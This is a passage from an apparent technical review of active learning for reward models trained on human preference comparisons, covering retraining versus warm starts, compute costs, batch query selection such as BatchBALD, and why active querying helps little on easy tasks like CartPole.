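*Deep Active Learning* (2024) compared retraining with continued training over a full run of active learning on images. Retraining was about four percentage points better in the second and third rounds, but its lead then shrank and disappeared. Ash and Adams had earlier seen the opposite trend. The early rounds matter most for a task that needs only a few dozen labels, so the 2024 results favor retraining most in small runs, where it also takes the least compute.

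The training schedule may account for some of the disagreement. Ash and Adams kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fixed during training, while many other researchers start with a high rate and gradually lower it. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that raising the rate again when the remaining data arrived closed the gap in a warm-start experiment. Repeatedly raising and lowering the rate also avoided almost all of the gap.

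Keeping the old labels may matter more than resetting the weights. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues of image classifiers trained on data that arrived in stages. By the tenth stage, a warm-started classifier that still trained on all earlier data was about as good as one retrained from scratch, while a classifier that trained on none of the earlier data was about 17 percentage points worse. The 3,000-label buffer falls between these cases because it kept just over half of the labels.

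Researchers now usually treat the warm-start problem as a case of *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn as training goes on. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes a network that can no longer fit new data from one that fits its data but does badly on unseen examples. Warm starts cause the second problem. *FIRE* (2026) lists several possible warning signs, such as neurons that have stopped responding and weights that keep growing, but according to *AltNet* (2025), the underlying cause is still unknown.

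The problem may also depend on how abruptly the data change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the change is gradual. The clips in a reward-modelling run come from an agent that improves gradually, so a warm-started reward model may suffer less than experiments with sudden changes suggest. But sudden change can't fully explain the problem, because Ash and Adams found the gap even when the distribution didn't change.

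### What retraining costs

Retraining after every batch means going over the old labels again and again. Say the system collects $N$ labels in batches of $b$, and the reward model makes $E$ passes over all labels so far after each batch. There are $N/b$ rounds, and round $k$ uses $kb$ labels. The total number of example passes, meaning the times the network trains on a single labelled query, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N/b} E\,k\,b \;=\; E\,b \cdot \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{b}\left(\frac{N}{b}+1\right) \;=\; \frac{E\,N\,(N+b)}{2b}.$$

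For 100 labels and 100 passes per round, this comes to 505,000 example passes if the system chooses one query at a time and 55,000 if it chooses ten. Training once, after collecting all the labels, takes 10,000. An ensemble of five networks multiplies each figure by five. With one query at a time, the total grows with the square of the number of labels, so 200 labels take about two million passes.

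These numbers are small for CartPole but much larger for Atari. The reward model in the 2017 Atari system processed about one label for every ten agent steps, so a run of 50 million steps took roughly five million example passes. Retraining from scratch after every 10 new labels, with 100 passes over all the labels collected so far, would take about 150 million example passes by the time there were 5,500 labels.

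A warm start saves computation only if the reward model needs fewer passes to converge. If training still makes $E$ passes over all the labels in each round, the formula is the same.

Retraining the agent takes additional compute, often more than retraining the reward model. If the agent trains from scratch after every $m$ labels, it trains $N/m$ times, so 100 labels require 100 training runs with $m=1$ and 20 with $m=5$. For this reason, Clarke set $m$ and $b$ separately after his first tests, as in Repeated CartPole, where $b$ was 1 and $m$ was 5. The drawback is that all the queries in a round come from one sample of the agent's earlier behaviour, even if the reward model has changed a lot since then.

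Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those 2017 prices, a retraining schedule that doubled the computing cost would have had to save more than two thirds of the labels to break even.

### Cheaper routes

Updating a reward model takes the least compute if it trains only on the new labels. But Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Batch Active Learning Using Continual Learning Techniques*, found that this works badly in active learning. They had an image classifier choose new images by entropy and train only on those. After each round, its accuracy on images from earlier rounds fell sharply, and its accuracy on held-out images stopped improving. It did worse on most of the old batches than on images it had never trained on. Active selection contributes to this because each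 batch contains the images the model was uncertain about at the time, so the batches differ from one another and from the pool as a whole.

*Replay* avoids most of the forgetting by mixing a sample of old labels into each minibatch of new ones. Das and colleagues tested five versions on images, text, medical scans and cell data. Replay cut training time to about a third of that needed for retraining, at similar accuracy. The versions that also kept the model's outputs on old examples close to its earlier outputs generally did best. For comparison, they tried warm starts on all the labels, which save less time because the model still trains on an ever larger set.

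Das and colleagues also tested Clarke's original worry about uncertainty more directly than the CartPole test did. They compared the entropy scores that replay-trained and retrained models gave to held-out examples, and found a positive correlation in every round. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because an acquisition function only uses the top of the ranking, and two sets of scores can correlate overall but rank different queries first. The experiment also measured entropy rather than disagreement within an ensemble, which BALD depends on.

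Another option is to retrain from scratch only occasionally. The image-labelling system in *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (2018) reset its network after every 30,000 questions and then trained it for 75 passes. The resets were crucial for good performance. A variant also trained the network for five passes, without a reset, after every 3,000 questions, but only two of the query strategies seemed to benefit.

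In the example with 100 labels, a similar schedule might retrain the model for 100 passes after every tenth label and, after each of the other labels, update it with ten passes over all the labels so far. The retraining takes 55,000 example passes and the short updates take 45,000. Together they take about a fifth of the computation needed to retrain after every label, and the system can still choose its queries one at a time.

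Partial resets keep some of what the network has learned. *Reducing the Long Tail Losses in Scientific Emulations with Active Learning* (2021) used one such method, shrink-and-perturb, to save training time during active learning. But the benefit seems to depend on the network. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), shrink-and-perturb and resetting the last layer both worked well on VGG-16, a large image classifier, and sometimes beat training from scratch. On smaller networks they gave only marginal gains, while penalties on the weights generally did better than training from scratch. The reward models in the 2017 robot tasks had two layers of 64 units, so the results for small networks are probably more relevant.

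Several such measures can be combined. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, trained an image classifier on 70 classes and then added 30 more, keeping all the old data. Retraining from scratch reached 65.9% accuracy and a plain warm start 65.3%. Shrink-and-perturb raised the warm start to 66.4%, and a penalty that pulled the weights towards their original random values raised it to 68.6%. The penalty also raised retraining from scratch to 67.9%, so only part of the gain came from fixing a problem specific to warm starts. Combining both measures with a selection of useful old examples and a shorter learning-rate schedule matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch while using up to 2.7 times less computation.

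One could also leave most of the network alone and refit only its last layer. Write $\phi(\sigma)$ for the sum, over the steps of a clip, of the values that the earlier layers pass to the last one. The predicted gap between two clips is then

$$\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2) = w \cdot \left(\phi(\sigma^1) - \phi(\sigma^2)\right),$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting $w$ to the comparisons is logistic regression, the one method in Ash and Adams' experiments that a warm start did not significantly harm. It is also very cheap, since the network has to compute $\phi$ only once for each clip.

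However, the earlier layers stay fixed. If they were trained on the first few dozen labels, they may not represent features of the environment that matter later, and no choice of $w$ can recover those features. The method makes more sense when the earlier layers come from extensive training on something else, as in reward models built on a frozen language model.

### Pooling labels and restarting the policy

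Developers face the same choices when they train language models in rounds. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same loop, but written responses replace the clips and a language model, called the policy, replaces the agent. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how much to carry over from one round to the next. They were interested in overoptimisation, where the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls.

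Their experiments ran for four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 instructions, and most used eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by 2025 standards. A reward model with seven billion parameters served as the annotator and also measured the true quality of the responses.

Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model each round, starting from the same pretrained network with a new random output layer. They compared training on the latest round's labels, on a sample from all rounds that was no bigger than one round's set, and on all the labels so far. Using all the labels gave clearly the best policies. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest labels, which suggests that the number of labels mattered more than their age.

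With five passes per round, training on all the labels collected so far works out to 50,000 example passes over the four rounds, compared with 20,000 for training on only the latest labels. With the smaller reward model, Wolf and colleagues found no method that performed as well with less computation. With the larger one, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or taking the lowest score, came close by the fourth round. Their results support keeping old labels, but they don't show whether resetting the weights is necessary, because the experiments neither warm-started the reward model nor chose queries by uncertainty.

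They also compared starting points for the policy in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. A policy that carried on from the previous round could not recover once it had overoptimised, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that started from a point between the old and new weights improved steadily on average, but did not fully catch up with one that restarted completely. Restarting means repeating the policy's training in each round, which limits how far the policy can improve. Clarke had seen a similar effect on CartPole, where agents that carried on from the previous round did worse than agents that started over. He attributed this to their earlier training on poorer reward models.

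## How many queries should be chosen at once?

Updating the reward model after every label takes a lot of compute, so most systems choose several queries, collect all the answers and then retrain. They usually take the $b$ queries with the highest scores. But an acquisition function scores each query as if the annotator would answer no others. Clarke suspected that this had harmed active querying in the 2017 system.

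Suppose four reward functions, A, B, C and D, are equally likely to be right, so identifying the right one takes two bits of information, and suppose the annotator makes no mistakes. In one query, the annotator will prefer the first clip if A or B is right and the second clip if C or D is right. The answer rules out half of the possibilities, so it provides one bit. A second query with different clips might also separate A and B from C and D. It would provide one bit on its own, but the first answer already determines the second, so the two together still provide only one bit. If the second query instead separates A and C from B and D, the two answers identify the reward function and the batch provides two bits.

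| Queries in the batch | Sum of separate scores (bits) | Information in all the answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| AB/CD and AB/CD | 2 | 1 |
| AB/CD and AC/BD | 2 | 2 |
| AB/CD, AC/BD and AD/BC | 3 | 2 |

Scoring each query separately gives the first two batches the same scores, although one batch provides twice as much information as the other. In the third batch, any two queries give two bits, but their answers determine the answer to the third. So a batch can be redundant even if no two of its queries are alike.

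Choosing one query at a time avoids the problem. Once the annotator answers the first query, the two remaining reward functions agree about every other query of the AB/CD kind, so the scores of those queries drop to zero.

Random selection has an accidental advantage here, because it tends to produce varied batches. Suppose a pool of 1,000 queries contains ten groups of 100 very similar queries. If every query in one group scores slightly higher than the rest of the pool, the ten highest-scoring queries all come from that group. Ten random queries come from 6.5 groups on average. Their average score is lower, but the reward model may well learn more from them.

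### Scoring the batch as a whole

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of separate scores with the information that all the answers together would give about the model's parameters. Write $x_1, \dots, x_b$ for the queries, $y_1, \dots, y_b$ for their answers, $\theta$ for the parameters and $\mathcal D$ for the labels so far. Taking the $b$ highest BALD scores maximises

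$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} I(y_i; \theta \mid x_i, \mathcal D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. BatchBALD maximises

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b; \theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, \mathcal D) = H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, \mathcal D] - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb E_\theta\, H[y_i \mid x_i, \theta].$$

The label noise subtracted is the same in the joint score and in the sum of the BALD scores, because the answers are independent of one another once we know the parameters. The first term differs because the joint score uses the entropy of the whole set of answers. If the answers are correlated, this is lower than the sum of their separate entropies. The joint score therefore never exceeds the sum of the BALD scores, and the two are equal for a single query.

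In an ensemble, each member's probability for a set of answers is the product of its probabilities for the separate answers, and the ensemble's probability is the average over its members. For example, if an ensemble's two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the annotator prefers clip 1 of a pair, the pair has a BALD score of 0.53 bits. If the batch contains this pair twice, the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 both times is $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.41$. The probability is also 0.41 for clip 2 both times, and 0.09 for each of the two mixed outcomes. The joint entropy is 1.68 bits and the label noise is 0.94 bits, so the joint score is 0.74 bits. The second copy therefore adds only 0.21 bits, whereas summing the BALD scores would count another 0.53.

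The formula gives a second copy of a query some value because it treats the second answer as a fresh, noisy one. This makes sense for a person who might change their mind, but a synthetic annotator always repeats its answer, so the second copy adds no information.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Kirsch and colleagues build it up greedily.

1. Start with the query that has the highest BALD score.
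2. For each remaining candidate, compute the joint score of the batch so far plus that candidate.
3. Add the candidate that gives the highest joint score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has $b$ queries.

This procedure always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible joint score. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a candidate adds less to the score when the batch already contains more queries. But the guarantee covers only the score, and a useless batch can score highly if the model's uncertainty estimates are poor.

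Another difficulty is that the number of possible sets of answers doubles with each two-way comparison. Ten queries have 1,024 possible sets, and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$. For larger batches, Kirsch and colleagues estimate the joint entropy from a random sample of 10,000 sets of answers, which adds noise. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation for large batches that takes less computation, and tests it on images and text.

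A small ensemble sets a tighter limit, because the answers can't give more information than it takes to identify one member, which is $\log_2 T$ bits for $T$ equally weighted members. This is 2.3 bits for Clarke's ensemble of five and 1.6 bits for the ensemble of three in the 2017 system. After a few well-chosen queries, the joint score is close to that limit, and the remaining candidates appear to add almost nothing. Kirsch and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout with 10 to 100 samples, and 100 samples raise the limit to 6.6 bits.

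### Results on images

Kirsch and colleagues first tested BatchBALD on a set of handwritten digits that contained three slightly different copies of every image. They selected images in batches of ten. BALD did worse than random selection, and worse still with more copies, while BatchBALD still performed well. Selecting by variation ratios or standard deviation did about as well as random selection.

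In Repeated CartPole, by contrast, BALD coped with duplicates and random querying didn't, because a single pair filled half of the pool and BALD could learn to avoid it between queries. In the digit experiment, every image had the same number of copies, so ten random draws from tens of thousands of images would hardly ever include two copies of the same one.

BatchBALD also helped on the ordinary digits. With batches of ten, it needed a median of 90 images over six runs to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, compared with 120 and 250 for BALD. BALD got much worse as the batch grew from one image to 40, while BatchBALD got only slightly worse. With batches of ten, BatchBALD performed almost as well as BALD did with single images, and it took far less time because the network needed retraining less often.

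Factors other than the choice of batch also mattered. Gal and colleagues needed 335 images to reach 95% with BALD in batches of ten, while Kirsch and colleagues needed 250 with the same acquisition function and batch size. Kirsch and colleagues attributed the difference to the network, its settings and its retraining. That difference of 85 images is larger than the 50 they saved by switching to BatchBALD.

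On a harder dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat both BALD and random selection. BALD did no better than random selection, even with batches of five, because it undersampled some classes. On a large set of photographs, starting from a pretrained network, BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy after 1,170 labels, while BALD needed 1,330.

### Batch size on CartPole

Clarke cited the result on letters and digits as a reason to suspect that large batches cause problems in reward modelling. To test this, he ran BALD on CartPole with batches of ten and with single queries, retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch. With single queries, the agent needed fewer labels to solve the task. He did 20 runs with batches of ten and six with single queries. If individual runs vary equally in both versions, the standard error for single queries is about 1.8 times as large.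 Clarke took the result as good evidence that BALD had been choosing queries that were individually informative but gave overlapping information.

The improvement has other possible explanations. In Clarke's protocol, the agent trained once after each batch, so with single queries it would have trained after every label. If 21 labels are enough to solve the task, an agent using single queries can solve it at 21, but one using batches of ten can't until 30. Training after every label also gives an unstable agent more chances to reach the threshold by luck, and it refreshes the pool more often. These effects would help random querying too. Clarke had no random baseline at either batch size in this test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from less redundant queries.

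Clarke later repeated the comparison in a gridworld with a goal cell and a lava cell. BALD again did worse with batches of ten, though he used only three random seeds. By then he was using the same procedure as in Repeated CartPole, choosing and labelling one query at a time but training the agent only at the end of each round, so the training schedule is less likely to explain the result. He suggested that BatchBALD might speed up this procedure by choosing all of a round's queries without retraining the reward model in between, but he didn't test it.

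The very large first batch in the Atari experiments can explain little of the mixed results of 2017. It contained 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's behavior, and active selection had no answers to learn from at that stage, so choosing them all at once could do little harm. Smaller batches could have helped only after the first few answers.

The later Atari labels arrived gradually while the reward model kept training. According to Christiano and colleagues, the labelling rate fell to about half its initial value after five million frames, and by their formula it would be a tenth after 45 million. Clarke couldn't determine how many queries the system chose at once during this stage. Oversized batches may have contributed to the poor results, but the first 500 comparisons are weak evidence that they did.

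### Batches of robot comparisons

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), a robotics paper, tests batch selection on comparisons more directly. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-built features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, so the learner only has to find the weights. The information gained from comparing two trajectories depends on the difference between their features, a vector $\psi$, so two queries are similar if their $\psi$ vectors are close together.

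The batch methods build on an existing method that designs one query at a time. That earlier method searches all possible starting states and actions for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most candidate weights. The batch methods instead draw 500,000 pairs in advance, keep the 200 with the highest scores and choose ten of those in one of four ways.

- *Greedy selection* takes the ten highest scores.
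- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, but only with queries on the outer edge of the set, which spreads the choices further apart.
- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar queries, removes the one with the lower score and repeats this until ten remain.

The batch methods were much faster. These are the average times to generate one query, in seconds:

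| Task | One at a time | Greedy | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

At these speeds, generating 60 queries for Tosser, a task where a robot throws an object at a basket, takes about two and a half hours one at a time and four minutes in batches with successive elimination. Avoiding redundancy took almost no extra time. But part of the difference between single queries and batches comes from searching a continuous space instead of a fixed list, and Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this could bias the comparison.

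Accuracy was measured by how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. On a simple linear system, over ten runs, the one-at-a-time method learned the most from a given number of queries. Successive elimination came next, then boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection, with random querying last. The other three batch methods were significantly better than greedy selection. All four used the same scores and differed only in how they chose the batch, so this is good evidence that redundant queries waste comparisons.

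On Lunar Lander and Tosser, choosing one query at a time did worse than choosing ten at once. Bıyık and Sadigh think the continuous search may have settled on poor queries, since its objective has many local optima. The batch methods avoided this by choosing from a fixed list. A poor search can cancel out the benefit of updating after every answer, so these two tasks don't show that an annotator should answer ten queries before the model updates.

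Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used mutual information as the score, as BALD does, and added a method based on a *determinantal point process*. This is a probability distribution over sets that favours varied ones. Each query $i$ has a score $q_i$, and each pair of queries has a similarity $S_{ij}$, which is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 as their feature differences move apart. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing queries $i$ and $j$ as a batch of two is proportional to

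$$q_i^2\, q_j^2\, (1 - S_{ij}^2).$$

If two queries both score 1 and have a similarity of 0.95, this comes to about 0.10. Replacing the second with a query that scores only 0.5 but has a similarity of 0.2 to the first raises the result to 0.24, so the lower-scoring query makes a better batch. For more than two queries, the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities replaces this expression. Finding the best batch exactly is intractable, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the query that increases the determinant most.

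Distance between features is only a rough guide to redundancy. Swapping the two clips in a query reverses the sign of $\psi$, so the two versions can be far apart even though they are the same question. Distance also doesn't identify the third kind of batch in the table at the start of this section, where the queries are all different but two of the answers determine the third.

Even so, the method worked well in simulation. Biyik and colleagues tested it on five tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each and a simulated user who made no mistakes. The method learned significantly faster than all the other batch methods on every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination was best. Greedy selection ranked last overall. A direct search for the ten queries with the most joint information came third, but it had little time to search the roughly $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose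 ten queries from 200.

The batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per query, while generating queries one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per query and was not feasible for Fetch, a robot arm. One-at-a-time selection again did badly on Lunar Lander and Tosser. Within the first four minutes, the determinantal method had learned more than both one-at-a-time selection and random querying on every task where Biyik and colleagues could compare them.

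Batches also worked with people. Ten users each answered 150 queries per task, chosen in batches of ten by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 were enough for throwing. But the users didn't try any other method, so the study doesn't show how many answers successive elimination saved.

These methods rely on good features, and a neural reward model has to learn its own. The inputs to the network's last layer could serve as features, but with few labels they may not reflect what matters for the task. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got no benefit from selecting for coverage as well as uncertainty, even though they chose 100 or 200 queries at once. Avoiding redundancy therefore seems to help less when the measure of similarity is poor or the candidates are already varied.

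### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments give conflicting results on the best batch size. The clearest support for small batches comes from *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which studied language models. Its proposed selection methods produced better reward models and more stable results with small batches than with large ones, while the other methods showed no clear trend.

Batch size made little difference in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), which uses each batch of comparisons to rule out some of the possible reward functions. Batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave similar results on Walker, a simulated walking robot, with 20% of the labels wrong. But all of these batches are small, and wrong labels may make similar queries within a batch less wasteful, because a second answer to a similar question can correct the first.

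In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a vision-language model compares images of a robot arm's behaviour. The arm learned more slowly on all four tasks with five labels per batch than with 10, 20 or 40, and there was little difference between the larger sizes. But the larger batches seem to have meant more labels in total, so the experiment is better evidence of how many labels the arm needed than of how to divide a fixed number into batches.

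*RENEW* (2026) does hold the total number of labels fixed, at 10,000. It uses preferences to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. For each starting state, the system draws several possible outcomes from the model and compares the best of them with each of the others. Drawing more outcomes gives more information per starting state but uses more labels per update. With two outcomes, the model got 156 updates of about 64 labels each, and with eight, it got only 22 updates of about 450 labels each. The loss of updates outweighed the extra information. A system that trains repeatedly on its stored labels would suffer less, because it can make any number of updates after each batch.

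Batch size can also depend on how much computation retraining takes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects 361, 1,521 or 6,241 comparisons per round, depending on the environment. Its authors chose these numbers partly to limit the computation needed to train a new policy after every update of the reward function, and partly to keep differences in label efficiency between methods visible.

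### Waiting time and parallel labelling

Smaller batches save labels but make the annotator wait more often. Say the annotator takes $a$ seconds to answer a query, and the system takes $R$ seconds to retrain the reward model and choose the next batch. If a single annotator waits through every update, collecting $N$ labels in batches of $b$ takes

$$N\left(a + \frac{R}{b}\right)$$

seconds. With $a = 4$ and $R = 60$, this comes to 64 seconds per label for single queries, 10 seconds for batches of ten and 4.6 seconds for batches of a hundred. A hundred labels take an hour and 47 minutes one at a time. If batches of ten are so redundant that the system needs 150 labels instead, collecting them still takes only 25 minutes, though the annotator spends ten minutes answering instead of about seven.

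Most of the saving comes from the first increase in batch size. Batches of a hundred are faster than batches of ten only if they need less than about 2.2 times as many labels. If retraining takes one second instead of a minute, single queries take five seconds per label and even an infinitely large batch would take four, so batches save time only if they need less than 25% more labels than single queries.

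With several annotators, asking one query at a time leaves all but one of them idle, so each batch should have at least one query per annotator. This assumes they all want the same thing from the agent. If their preferences differ, their answers reflect several reward functions, and a single reward model will average over them.

The 2017 system avoided some waiting by collecting labels while the reward model trained. Contractors could keep answering, but the system chose their queries before it had learned from the latest answers. The server still sometimes ran out of clips, and the instructions told contractors to wait a minute and refresh the page.

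Large batches also save computation, since doubling the batch size almost halves the time spent retraining the reward model. If each update also requires training a new agent, saving computation may matter more than saving labels. A large batch is then the right choice, preferably with a selection method that accounts for redundancy. With a synthetic annotator, or with a fast reward model and one person willing to wait between queries, there is little reason to choose more than one query at a time.

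The best batch size may also change during training. Both robotics papers suggest starting with small batches and increasing them, because the first answers are the most informative. This makes sense for their linear reward, where a few answers already narrow down the weights. A neural reward model that starts from random weights can't yet be used to identify useful queries, so its first batch can be larger and random without losing much. *RENEW* provides some support for this. When its world model was trained from scratch, uncertainty was about the same everywhere, and active selection had little advantage over uniform sampling.

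## Why does active querying gain little when the reward is easy to learn?

After Clarke switched to retraining from scratch and choosing one query at a time, BALD still did no better than random querying on CartPole. His next explanation was that the task was too easy. In his later tests, about 30 labels were enough to solve it, so even a perfect choice of queries could not save more than that. The ensemble also had to learn from those few labels before its disagreement could reliably identify useful queries, so BALD may have been choosing badly for much of the run.

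These are separate problems. Better uncertainty estimates would improve the choice of queries, but they can't create savings on a task that needs hardly any labels. A simple model shows how the two problems combine. Say random querying needs $N$ labels. Active querying has to spend its first $n_0$ labels on random queries, because the ensemble can't yet rank them, and after that each chosen query is worth $k$ random ones. If $N$ is larger than $n_0$, the number of labels saved is

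$$(N - n_0)\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

and otherwise it is zero. With $n_0 = 20$ and $k = 2$, a task that needs 1,000 random labels needs only 510 with active querying. A task that needs 30 still needs 25. At the speed of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, the five labels saved are worth 15 to 25 seconds of work.

Such a small saving is also hard to detect. Clarke's CartPole test compared two averages of 20 runs each. If the number of labels needed had a standard deviation of 15 between runs, the difference between those averages would have a standard error of 4.7 labels, about as large as the saving.

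Clarke expected uncertainty estimates to be poor until about the 50th label. He took this number from Gal and colleagues' digit experiment, where he saw no significant difference between BALD and random selection up to that point, so it is only a rough guide for comparisons of clips. It can't be a strict threshold, because BALD coped with the duplicates in Repeated CartPole after a similarly small number of labels.

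Biased early estimates do more harm than noisy ones. If the scores are pure noise, taking the highest is the same as choosing at random, which wastes computation but no labels. But suppose the members of an ensemble disagree most about clips with unusually fast movement, only because large inputs magnify the differences between their starting weights. The system will then keep selecting clips with fast movement, whether or not speed matters to the annotator, and random querying will do better.

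### A gridworld with one goal

Clarke looked for the same pattern in a second environment, a four-by-four grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the bottom left corner. Everything else earns 0, and an episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. Clarke counted the task as solved once the agent reached the goal in 95% of episodes.

An agent that moves at random reaches the goal in 17% of its clips, so in a random pair, exactly one clip reaches the goal $2 \times 0.17 \times 0.83 = 28\%$ of the time. Ten random queries contain nearly three such pairs on average, and the chance that they contain none is only 4%. Even a selector that found such a pair with every query would get its first three only about eight queries sooner than random querying.

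BALD did no better than random querying here, as Clarke had predicted. But he ran each method only once, and on CartPole he had needed 40 runs to get a stable average, so this result adds little evidence.

In the same experiment, the BALD scores were low for the first ten labels, high from the tenth to the thirtieth, and low again after that. The late fall makes sense because the reward model had little left to learn by then. But the scores should have been high at the start, when the reward model had so few labels that almost any answer would have been informative. Low early scores would be expected if all the ensemble members predicted probabilities near 0.5, which BALD treats as label noise.

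Still, low scores don't necessarily lead to bad choices. If three queries should score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 but instead score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, BALD still picks the third. Evidence that the early choices were bad would have to show that BALD ranked the queries in the wrong order.

### What the average BALD scores show

Clarke's other evidence is the high average BALD score in Repeated CartPole. Over four runs it was 0.16 (standard error 0.02), compared with 0.06 (standard error 0.01) in ordinary CartPole. He had expected a lower average because the copies are redundant.

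However, the copies only become redundant once the annotator has labelled one of them. Until then, every copy should have the same score as the original. Write $s$ for the score of the copied pair, which appears 51 times in the pool of 100, and $m$ for the average score of the other 49. The average over the pool is

$$0.51\,s + 0.49\,m.$$

If $m$ is 0.06 and the copied pair happens to score 0.26, this comes to 0.16, even if every estimate is sound.

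But this can't be the whole explanation. If the copied pair is random, $s$ should equal $m$ on average over many rounds. The average should then be about the same as in an ordinary pool before the annotator labels a copy, and about half as large afterwards. The system scores the pool five times in each round. If BALD chooses a copy first, the average over the round should be $(1 + 4 \times 0.49)/5 = 0.59$ times the ordinary one. If it never chooses a copy, the average should not drop. Sound estimates should therefore average between 0.035 and 0.06, unless the copied pairs had unusually high scores round after round.

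Clarke was right to find 0.16 odd, but the scores may still have been good enough to guide selection. His averages cover all the queries in a run. In the gridworld, the scores rose and fell as labels came in, so runs of different lengths could have different averages even if the estimates were equally good. BALD's good results in Repeated CartPole also suggest that it ranked the copies low enough to avoid most of them. A more direct test would be to record the copied pair's score just before and just after the annotator labels one of the copies.

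### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Research on image classification suggests that accurate uncertainty estimates may not be enough for active querying to help. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) that a learner with few labels should query typical examples first and uncertain ones only later.

Their argument starts from a learner that faces an easy region of inputs and a hard one, and learns each separately. The easy region contains a share $p$ of all inputs. A label in the hard region reduces the error there only as much as a fraction $\alpha$ of a label would in the easy region. With $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one, the total error is

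$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2),$$

where $E$ is a function that falls as labels accumulate. In their example, $E(m) = e^{-m}$, $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. One more label then reduces the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-m_1}$ in the easy region and $0.02\,e^{-0.1 m_2}$ in the hard one.

Suppose the learner has been choosing at random, so 80% of its labels are in the easy region. When $m_1 + m_2 = 1$, in the arbitrary units of the example, the rates are 0.36 for the easy region and 0.02 for the hard one, so the next label should go to the easy region. When the total is 10, the rates are 0.0003 and 0.016, so the next label should go to the hard region. The better choice changes from the easy region to the hard one at a total of about 4.7.

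Hacohen and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs, with one to ten new labels per class in each round. The uncertainty methods, including BALD, matched random selection or did worse. Their own method, TypiClust, did much better. It groups the images by features a network learned without labels, then picks the most typical image from each of the largest groups that don't yet contain a label.

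Poor uncertainty estimates could have explained this result, so they also tried better ones. They trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its uncertainty to choose images for a new network. The new network started with ten labels and got ten more at a time. Averaged over 100 trained networks, choosing the images the first network was most uncertain about worked even worse than the ordinary uncertainty methods.

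This shows that hard images are a bad choice at the start, but not that BALD would fail with accurate estimates. A network trained on ten labels should be uncertain about almost every image, including ordinary ones, whereas a network trained on every label is uncertain mainly about ambiguous or unusual images. BALD is supposed to measure the uncertainty that comes from having few labels.

The advice to choose typical examples may also need changing for clips. In the gridworld, 83% of a random agent's clips never reach the goal, so two typical clips tie. A few ties help teach the reward model that ordinary movement earns nothing, but it also has to be trained on a clip that reaches the goal. The advice to choose varied clips is probably safer.

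### One method for small and large budgets

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, propose a method that moves gradually from representative examples to uncertain ones. It chooses a set $S$ of examples to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k(x_n, x').$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x_n$, and $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical examples to 0 for very different ones. An example in the pool is covered if a similar example has a label, and covering an uncertain example counts for more.

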